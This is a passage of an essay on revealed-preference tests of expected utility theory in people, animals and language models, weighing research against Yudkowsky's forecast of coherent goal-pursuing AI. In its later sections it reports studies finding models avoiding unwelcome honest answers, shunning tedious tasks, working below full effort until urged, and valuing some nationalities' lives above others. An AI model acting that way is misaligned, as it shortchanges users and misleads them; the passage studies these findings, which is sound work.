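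Hardly anyone satisfies GARP perfectly over dozens of choices, so researchers usually measure how close people come. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear if we compare each purchase only with baskets that cost at most e times the budget. The shopper scores 9/12 = 0.75, so she may be wasting up to a quarter of her money. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, describe how a trader could exploit her. The trader buys each basket for $9 in the week when she doesn't want it and sells it to her for $12 in the week when she does, making $6 from the $24 she spends.

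The test assumes that her tastes stay the same. If she had guests in week 2 who loved apples, she would fail it without having made a mistake. The test can also be applied to choices other than purchases. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* applies GARP to people's judgements about 21 scenarios in which moral values conflict. Each subject could make up to 152 violations.

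### From consistency to expected utility

GARP requires only a stable ranking in which more is better. It doesn't involve probabilities, so people can satisfy it without maximising expected utility. To test expected utility, experimenters replace apples and bread with sums of money that people receive only if particular events happen. In a typical experiment, the subject divides a budget between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. The price of a point in each account changes from round to round.

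Someone who always puts everything in the left-hand account satisfies GARP, because she is maximising the amount in that account. But when the left-hand account is more expensive, she could have had the same chance of winning more money by choosing the other. Her choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should not accept a worse chance of doing well when a better one is available.

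Choices can respect stochastic dominance without fitting expected utility. Suppose someone makes three choices between gambles that each pay one of two amounts, depending on a coin toss.

| She chooses | She rejects |
|---|---|
| $1 or $8 | $2 or $6 |
| $2 or $4 | $1 or $5 |
| $5 or $6 | $4 or $8 |

If she maximises expected utility, the first two choices imply that

u(1) + u(8) ≥ u(2) + u(6)

u(2) + u(4) ≥ u(1) + u(5)

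Adding these and cancelling u(1) and u(2) gives u(4) + u(8) ≥ u(5) + u(6). So if she strictly prefers the gamble she picks in the third choice, no utilities fit her choices. Yet her choices don't form a cycle, and no gamble she rejects dominates the one she picks.

Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, developed a way to run this test on choices from whole budgets. They reduce a person's choices to a finite list of inequalities like the ones above, and a computer checks whether any utilities satisfy them all. Because they don't assume a particular shape for the utility function, a failure counts against expected utility itself.

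### How consistent are people?

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each subject divided 25 budgets between two accounts that were equally likely to be paid out. The mean efficiency score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a subject's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 budgets, even though more budgets make the test harder.

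Choi and colleagues also checked for violations of stochastic dominance by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped. Because the accounts were equally likely to pay, someone who cared only about the money and the odds should have been content with the mirrored choices too. The average score fell to 0.733.

People who were younger, richer or better educated tended to score higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the score of the person who managed a household's finances was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after accounting for factors including income, education and family structure. Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, but some unmeasured difference between households could still explain the correlation.

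Chen and colleagues found less evidence that consistency is a general ability. They ran a similar experiment with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and applied GARP to two years of the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 for the gambles in the experiment and 0.946 for the groceries, but each customer's two scores were essentially uncorrelated.

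The supermarket score may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues repeatedly shuffled each person's choices among the budgets that person had faced, and counted how often the shuffled choices scored higher than the real ones. This happened less than 5% of the time for 77% of people in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. Most people's high supermarket scores were therefore not clear evidence that they were maximising anything. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between accounts, divided money between themselves and a stranger, and chose amounts of ham and tomatoes. Correlations between their scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, so consistency does carry over to some extent between similar tasks.

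### Expected utility and its rivals

Polisson and colleagues applied their method to the earlier Berkeley experiment, which had 93 subjects. With a pass mark of 0.9, 75 subjects passed GARP, and 48 of those also passed the test for expected utility. With a pass mark of 0.95, 61 passed GARP, and 30 of those also passed the test for expected utility. In the Dutch sample, too, about half of the people who passed GARP made choices that fit expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito likewise found many subjects whose choices fit some utility function but not expected utility.

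The result depended on the odds. When one account had a 1/3 chance of paying and the other a 2/3 chance, only 18 of 46 subjects fitted expected utility at the 0.9 level, while 33 fitted rank-dependent utility. Rank-dependent utility has the same kind of formula as Buchak's theory and lets people give probabilities more or less weight than their face value. When the accounts were equally likely to pay, it fitted no more subjects than expected utility at the 0.9 level.

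Since Allais published his two choices, most theorists who wanted a more realistic theory have weakened independence and kept the other axioms. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, argue that independence is the wrong axiom to weaken. They gave 168 students 50 budgets each to divide among three equally likely accounts. With three accounts, choices that respect dominance are much less likely to fit expected utility by accident.

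| Requirement | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 63% |
| One that also respects stochastic dominance | 28% |
| Expected utility | 16% |

Far more students failed at the second step than at the third. The average score was 0.875 for dominance and 0.852 for expected utility, so the additional requirements of expected utility lowered it only slightly. For 85% of the students, the drop from a perfect score to their dominance score was bigger than the further drop to their expected utility score. A theory that gives up independence can't explain someone who puts less money in the cheaper of two equally likely accounts. Theories that allow circular preferences don't help either, because every student who violated GARP also contradicted themselves directly between two budgets, as the shopper did.

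Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested how well different theories predict people's choices, whereas the experiments above measure how well a person's choices fit together. They collected decisions on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest previous dataset. For each type of theory, they used a neural network to search for the version that fitted best, then tested that version on pairs not used for fitting. The scores below are the percentages of pairs for which each model correctly predicted the gamble most people chose.

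| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.8% |

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, allows for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. In this comparison, it improved on expected utility by less than one percentage point. The largest improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which none of the classic theories tested allows. The mixture model does this in a way that people can understand. It has two utility functions, one of which counts losses more heavily, and two ways of weighting probabilities, and which ones it uses depends on the pair of gambles. It also handles dominated gambles separately, because they were among the cases that simpler theories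 predicted badly.

A coin toss would predict half the choices correctly, so expected utility achieved about nine tenths of the best model's improvement over chance. That is impressive for such a short formula, but it isn't very strong evidence that people use it. In many pairs one gamble is probably much better than the other, so almost any sensible theory would predict the same choice. The expected utility model also assumed some randomness in people's choices, and a computer searched for the utility function that best fit thousands of them.

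### Monkeys and worms

In 2006 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologists Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food. When they made one food cheaper and adjusted the monkeys' budgets to compensate, the monkeys bought more of it, as a utility maximiser would. But the monkeys also chose between two traders. One showed them one piece of apple and sometimes added a second, and the other showed them two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys preferred the first trader, even though both handed over one piece half the time and two pieces the other half. A monkey that cared only about how much apple it got would have had no preference.

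In most other studies, animals make simple choices between pairs of items. Male fruit flies, for example, have a consistent order of preference among females from ten strains, and even slime moulds can make transitive choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* points out that such studies can't show whether an animal maximises utility, because they don't vary the amounts and so can't test whether the animal prefers more to less. When both the quality and the quantity of food varied, the worms' choices satisfied GARP.

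The same species can also have circular preferences. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, researchers found doses of three odours for which worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A group can produce such a cycle even if every member is consistent, as with the company board's majority vote, but the researchers ruled out that explanation for the worms. They traced the cycle to how one odour affects the response to another within single sensory neurons. A worm can therefore look like a utility maximiser when choosing between foods but not between smells.

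### When circular choices are best

In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer showed that an animal can make circular choices because it is maximising its fitness, meaning its expected success in surviving and reproducing. In their model, the options available now affect what the animal expects to be available later, so an option it doesn't choose today can still be useful as insurance against a run of bad luck.

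In a simplified example, a bird needs to find at least three grubs over two days to survive, and can search one place each day. The lawn always has one grub, and has a second with probability 0.1. The hedge has two grubs with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. A rotten log has three with probability 0.3 and otherwise none. Only two of the three places are accessible, and the bird expects the same two to be accessible the next day.

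| Accessible places | Chance of survival if it starts at the first | Chance of survival if it starts at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn and hedge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Hedge and log | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Log and lawn | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The bird should choose the lawn over the hedge, the hedge over the log, and the log over the lawn. The first choice is surprising, because the hedge would be much better than the lawn if the bird had to search the same place on both days. But if the bird starts on the lawn and finds two grubs, it is certain to find the third there the next day. If it finds only one, it has a 0.8 chance of finding two in the hedge. Its chance of survival is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If it starts at the hedge and finds nothing, it will die, since neither place can supply three grubs in a day. The lawn is not worth trying first when the alternative is the log, because the log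 is too unreliable to fall back on.

The time it takes to deal with an option can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes later work by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston, using the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose she has six months, and house A would earn her $40,000 in three months and house B $60,000 in six. If these are the only houses available, she should buy B. But if she could also earn $30,000 from house C in three months, she should buy A and then C, and earn $70,000. Adding C changes her choice between A and B, although her only goal is still to make money.

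### Explaining the misfits

One response to this evidence is that expected utility theory describes living things poorly. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, an online essay that its author labels low-confidence speculation, DragonGod argues that we can't predict people or other animals well by assuming that they maximise expected utility. On this view, their values, such as play and friendship, influence them in some contexts and not in others. One commenter replied that such an agent may still keep its values from conflicting without adopting a single utility function for everything.

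The results of Peterson and colleagues support DragonGod's emphasis on context, since context improved predictions the most. But they also show that saying expected utility theory "can't predict well" is too strong, at least for simple gambles. The theory is much better at predicting which gamble most people will choose than at fitting every choice one person makes.

Another response is that the theory holds roughly, and better when more is at stake. If so, the same individuals should become more consistent as the stakes rise. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys choosing between foods were more consistent when hungry. When one of them, Ada, was full, several of her preferences formed cycles. However, a full monkey may hardly care which food she gets, in which case she loses almost nothing by choosing inconsistently, and her cycles are weak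 evidence against the theory. Hunger may also simplify the problem by making calories matter more than taste or variety. In the Dutch experiment, each point was worth only €0.25, so a good test would offer the same people much larger sums and see whether their scores rose.

The bird's behavior suggests a third explanation, that observers sometimes describe the outcomes wrongly. Someone who records only where the bird searches will see a cycle. The cycle disappears if the outcomes are described as "lawn today, with the hedge available tomorrow" and "lawn today, with the log available tomorrow". This redescription meets Broome's standard because the difference gives the bird a good reason to choose differently.

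The insurance explanation can also be tested. Suppose the bird learns that all three places will be accessible tomorrow, whichever two it can choose from today. Its chance of survival is then 0.86 if it starts at the hedge, 0.82 if it starts on the lawn and 0.51 if it starts at the log, so its choices should no longer be circular. If they still are, insurance was not the explanation. Researchers could run a similar test on the worms by changing what each odour has signalled in the past. If the cycle stayed the same, it would look more like a side effect of how the worm's neurons work than a sensible response to what the smells mean.

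Each explanation probably accounts for some of the choices that don't fit the theory. Hidden outcomes are a poor explanation for the students who violated dominance, because the experimenters paid them in money and told them that the accounts were equally likely. If the students had enjoyed putting tokens in the expensive account, they should have done so regularly, but they didn't. A combination of mistakes and rules of thumb seems more likely.

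### Getting round a regulation

Yudkowsky predicts that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money, but the prediction needs more detail before anyone can test it.

Suppose a street trader makes $100 a day outside a railway station, and the city bans trading there. She could move to a side street just beyond the boundary and make $70. She could also keep trading at the station illegally, with a 40% chance each day of a $150 fine, leaving her $100 − 0.4 × $150 = $40 on average. If a day at home is worth $80 to her and she is neutral about risk, she should stop trading. She wants money and maximises expected utility, yet she doesn't get round the ban. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore holds only for people who have a workaround they value more than complying.

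Once we know these figures, the theory makes predictions that could much more easily turn out to be false. The trader should move to the side street if she can make more than $80 there, and go back to the station if the fine drops below $50. She should also respond the same way to a 20% chance of a $100 fine and a 40% chance of a $50 fine. If the 40% chance deters her much more, she is not the risk-neutral maximiser we assumed. And if no utility function fits her responses to a range of fines and probabilities, she isn't maximising expected utility over money at all.

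Even if she finds a workaround, she may not have planned it. A trader who tried new pitches at random and returned to whichever paid best would also end up in the side street. Timing could distinguish the two if the city announces the ban a month in advance. A planner can start looking for another pitch straight away, while someone who learns only from experience will keep going to the station until she stops making money there.

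Of the evidence here, the budget experiments come closest to testing Yudkowsky's example, because a change in prices also makes one way of getting money less attractive and another more so. Most people respond in a roughly consistent way, which supports his claim that people pursue what they want when circumstances change. But only 16% of Dembo and colleagues' students came within 5% of fitting expected utility, even though the experimenters had fixed the outcomes, prices and odds.

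## How well do the choices of language models fit?

In a September 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky made one forecast that went well beyond what everybody already knew about people. He expected that a large neural network trained until it could solve many novel problems would give weights to aspects of outcomes and to the paths events could take. He expected it, by default, to roughly multiply these two kinds of weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans.

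Researchers can now test parts of expected utility theory on language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems.

### What would confirm the forecast

Suppose a programming agent has only enough computing time left to work on one of two bugs. Fixing bug A is worth 6 to it and fixing bug B is worth 4. If it has a 50% chance of fixing A and a 90% chance of fixing B, the expected value is 3 for A and 3.6 for B, so it should work on B. If a hint raises its chance of fixing A to 70%, the expected value for A rises to 4.2 and the agent should switch. An agent that considered only what each fix was worth would choose A both times, and one that considered only its chances of success would choose B both times.

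A fair way to test Yudkowsky's forecast would be to estimate an agent's weights from some of its choices and use them to predict others. The forecast would hold up if these predictions were accurate for most highly capable systems, but not if each new choice implied different weights. A single counterexample couldn't refute it, because Yudkowsky said only that systems will tend to choose this way, and he didn't specify how much deviation "roughly" allows.

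### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for utility functions in 23 language models. Five were proprietary (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2), and 18 were open models from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Each question asked a model which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and the model had to answer with a single letter. They usually asked each question ten times, repeated it with the outcomes in the opposite order, and recorded how often the model chose each one. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on pairs where the model's preference looked close and on outcomes with few comparisons so far.

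They then fitted utilities to these frequencies. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time. The researchers checked the fitted utilities against choices they had not used for fitting.

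These predictions were more accurate for more capable models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. For the largest models, three randomly chosen outcomes had a less than 1% chance of forming a cycle, compared with 25% if the answers were chosen by coin toss.

A ranking without cycles can still violate independence, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose the utilities that fit a model's choices are 1.2 for $100 and −0.4 for nothing. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.4. If the utility that fits the model's choices between the lottery and other outcomes is 0.6, the error is 0.2. On average, this error was smaller for more capable models.

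The result is more impressive than it would be with von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which measures utilities with lotteries and so builds in some agreement with the formula. Mazeika and colleagues instead inferred utilities from how reliably a model chose one outcome over another, and nothing guarantees that these utilities will also predict its choices among lotteries. But a small average error doesn't show that the formula is better than its rivals. Buchak's theory with squared probabilities, for example, would give the same lottery a utility of −0.4 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 0, and a fair comparison would check which theory's prediction was closer.

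The error also fell with capability when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. The correlation between MMLU score and error was −0.68, so differences in MMLU score account for a little under half of the variation in error.

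Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 37% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### How much depends on the question

A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and typically picks one with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Engineers use the same formula to model a person who is rational apart from random noise. So any language model has a "utility function" over next words, but it is as uninformative as the one Shah's recipe gives a twitching robot. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore sets out conditions that the scores must meet before anyone treats them as preferences. For example, two labels for the same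 option should get the same probability.

The labels and positions of the options affect models' answers. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to pick a letter. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when they raised it to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, also made the fitted utilities much more accurate across many models.

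This is good evidence that a preference for the letter A can coexist with preferences about cars and money, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000. The model may be unable to compare the options, like the collector with the Fabergé egg. If it were indifferent, adding $100 should make it choose the money in both orders. If it instead kept choosing A across a wide range of prices, its preferences would be incomplete, even though a 50–50 split would look like indifference.

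The most disputed result was Mazeika and colleagues' calculation, from GPT-4o's choices, that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral answer contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

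A ranking from forced choices can suggest preferences that a model would not express if it had another option. But the lack of a neutral option doesn't obviously explain a ten-to-one ratio in how a model values lives. A model that valued all lives equally should save the larger number of people even when it can't give a neutral answer. Developers may also have trained GPT-4o to say that lives are equal, in which case its neutral answers could hide a real tendency to value some lives more than others.

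Khan and colleagues found similar problems in other models when they gave opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in human responses.

By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages and through changes in spelling, wording and labels. The two results are probably compatible. A model can reliably choose a free kayak over an asteroid impact while its answers to a survey question vary, so a ranking of very different outcomes will look stable even if close comparisons are not.

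*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much neutral answers affect the agreement between two rankings of a model's values. The researchers asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 imagined dilemmas. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, they did so 48% to 100% of the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, leaving out those answers raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

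However, when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral about nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices for a meaningful ranking. This suggests that much of the completeness in forced-choice experiments comes from the experimenters' instructions. The neutral answers aren't a failure of rationality, since "it depends" is often a sensible answer to a brief description of a dilemma.

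### From answers to actions

A model that chooses in an imagined dilemma is still only saying what it would do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models endorsed with their choices in concrete scenarios and called those choices revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model has no reason to think it is really controlling a runaway trolley. In their own experiments, models had to start the task they chose.

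They tested 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80. Most were more likely to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. This difference was larger in more capable models.

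In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had the models choose which of two questions to answer, and estimated a separate weight for each feature of the questions. Other things equal, when an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking one question but probably not to the person asking the other, the models chose the other about 86% of the time. These weights are fairly direct evidence for the first part of Yudkowsky's forecast, that systems will value aspects of outcomes to different degrees.

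More capable models also had fewer circular preferences among questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. The correlation was −0.60 among the 14 models left after excluding those that strongly favoured either the first or the second option because of its position. For a set of realistic work tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be chance.

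Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models because they consider circular choices incoherent, whatever causes them. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' view that position bias expresses indifference. An indifferent agent may choose either option, so a habit of choosing the first one doesn't violate any axiom, even though it produces circular choices when experimenters shuffle the order. The bias counts as incoherence only if it overrides a preference the model would otherwise show.

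*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. The models tested were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Utilities fitted to some of each model's answers predicted an average of 94.4% of its other answers. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

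| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

A model's ranking of outcomes predicted its other answers very well but had no detectable effect on the quality of its work.

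An expected utility maximiser could behave like this in some circumstances. If it had no reason to save effort, it would do its best for any outcome it liked even slightly. But the appeals to try hard improved the entries, so the models had not been doing their best. A maximiser might also ignore the prize because it doubted that the sponsor would deliver it. Such doubt is harder to reconcile with the last row, where the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, although training to avoid harmful requests might produce that reaction without the models weighing outcomes. The simplest explanation is that the ranking describes how these models answer questions about outcomes and has little influence on how well they write.

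Researchers can also use games to compare models' answers with their actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used those preferences to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predicted and actual choices differed most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves.

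*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) comes closer to the structure of the forecast, because it measures a model's beliefs as well as its utilities. Measuring both lets us tell whether a bad decision came from a factual mistake or from a preference the model's users don't share. The paper concludes that models fall short of maximising expected utility, though the theory still helps to diagnose their decisions.

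### Systematic and random errors

Yudkowsky's forecast is about systems that allocate resources between plans, and allocating them matters most in long tasks. Soares argued that success at such tasks goes together with wanting things, so one might expect capable models to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' errors fit this pattern or look more like accidents.

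They ran the same task at least 30 times and split a model's average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 12 half the time and 16 the other half. Its average is 14, so the squared bias is 16, the variance is 4, and the error-incoherence is 4/20, or 20%.

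The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on science questions, AI safety questions and, for some of the models, repairs to real software. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, so the pattern isn't just due to harder tasks taking longer. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally successful.

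As Qwen3 models got larger, a smaller share of their errors on easy questions was random. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal. Their measure supports this only in part, because it is the share of a model's error that comes from scatter in its answers, and that share can rise when the model improves. If a larger model answers 9 half the time and 13 the other half, its answers are no more scattered than the first model's, and its total error is 5 instead of 20. Its error-incoherence is still 80%, because its bias is so much smaller.

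Error-incoherence also differs from violating the axioms. A model could have circular preferences, like the diner's among pizza toppings, without any randomness, and a model with consistent preferences could still make random errors. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that capable models pursue goals reliably through long tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether they weigh outcomes by the formula.

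### Do these results test the forecast?

When language models have to choose, their choices mostly fit a stable ranking, and the fit is usually better in more capable models. The evidence for this is the strongest, but the claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's. There is less evidence that models multiply utility by probability. The lottery results in *Utility Engineering* suggest that they do, but those results come from hypothetical questions put to models released by early 2025. The closest evidence on how models divide limited resources between conflicting plans is that they avoid long, tedious tasks. That experiment didn't vary the chance of success, so it can't show whether models multiply or consider only how unpleasant a task is.

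Yudkowsky reasoned that training a system to solve hard problems would produce this structure, but language models could also pick it up by imitation. They first learn to imitate text by people, who constantly describe what they want and expect, and a model could acquire a consistent set of preferences by imitating a consistent character. More capable models are also better imitators, so both explanations predict that coherence will rise with capability.

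In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities when it answered as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same network can therefore produce very different rankings when its instructions change, and the utilities seem to belong to the character it is playing.

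Another result favours imitation over coherence more directly. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later. As models became more capable, their answers were fitted better by a hyperbolic curve, which also describes people's choices. On such a curve, $X in n months might be worth $X / (1 + 0.1n) now. Then $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, less than $1,000 now. But if both payments are delayed by two years, the $1,000 is worth about $294 and the $1,500 about $375. An agent that always discounted from the present in this way would plan to wait for the $1,500, then change its mind when the $1,000 became available. The experiment didn't test for such reversals. A steady discount rate would rule them out, but it fitted the more capable models' answers less well.

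Wang and colleagues argue that some preferences, such as the dislike of tedious work, don't obviously come from what developers reward. That may be true of the later training, but models may have learned this dislike from the text they were first trained on, since people have written a great deal about being bored. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell where the preferences come from without testing models that have only learned to predict text.

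If language models end up multiplying their weights because people roughly do, Yudkowsky's forecast will have come true, but it won't support his reason for making it. To test that reason, researchers could train one copy of a text-only-trained model to solve hard problems, leave another copy as it is, and give both choices like the one between the two bugs, but with outcomes nobody has written about. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) similarly tests whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human biases by using two invented currencies of equal value that people supposedly treat differently. If the problem-solving copy's choices followed the products of value and probability much more closely than the other copy's, imitation alone would not explain the difference.
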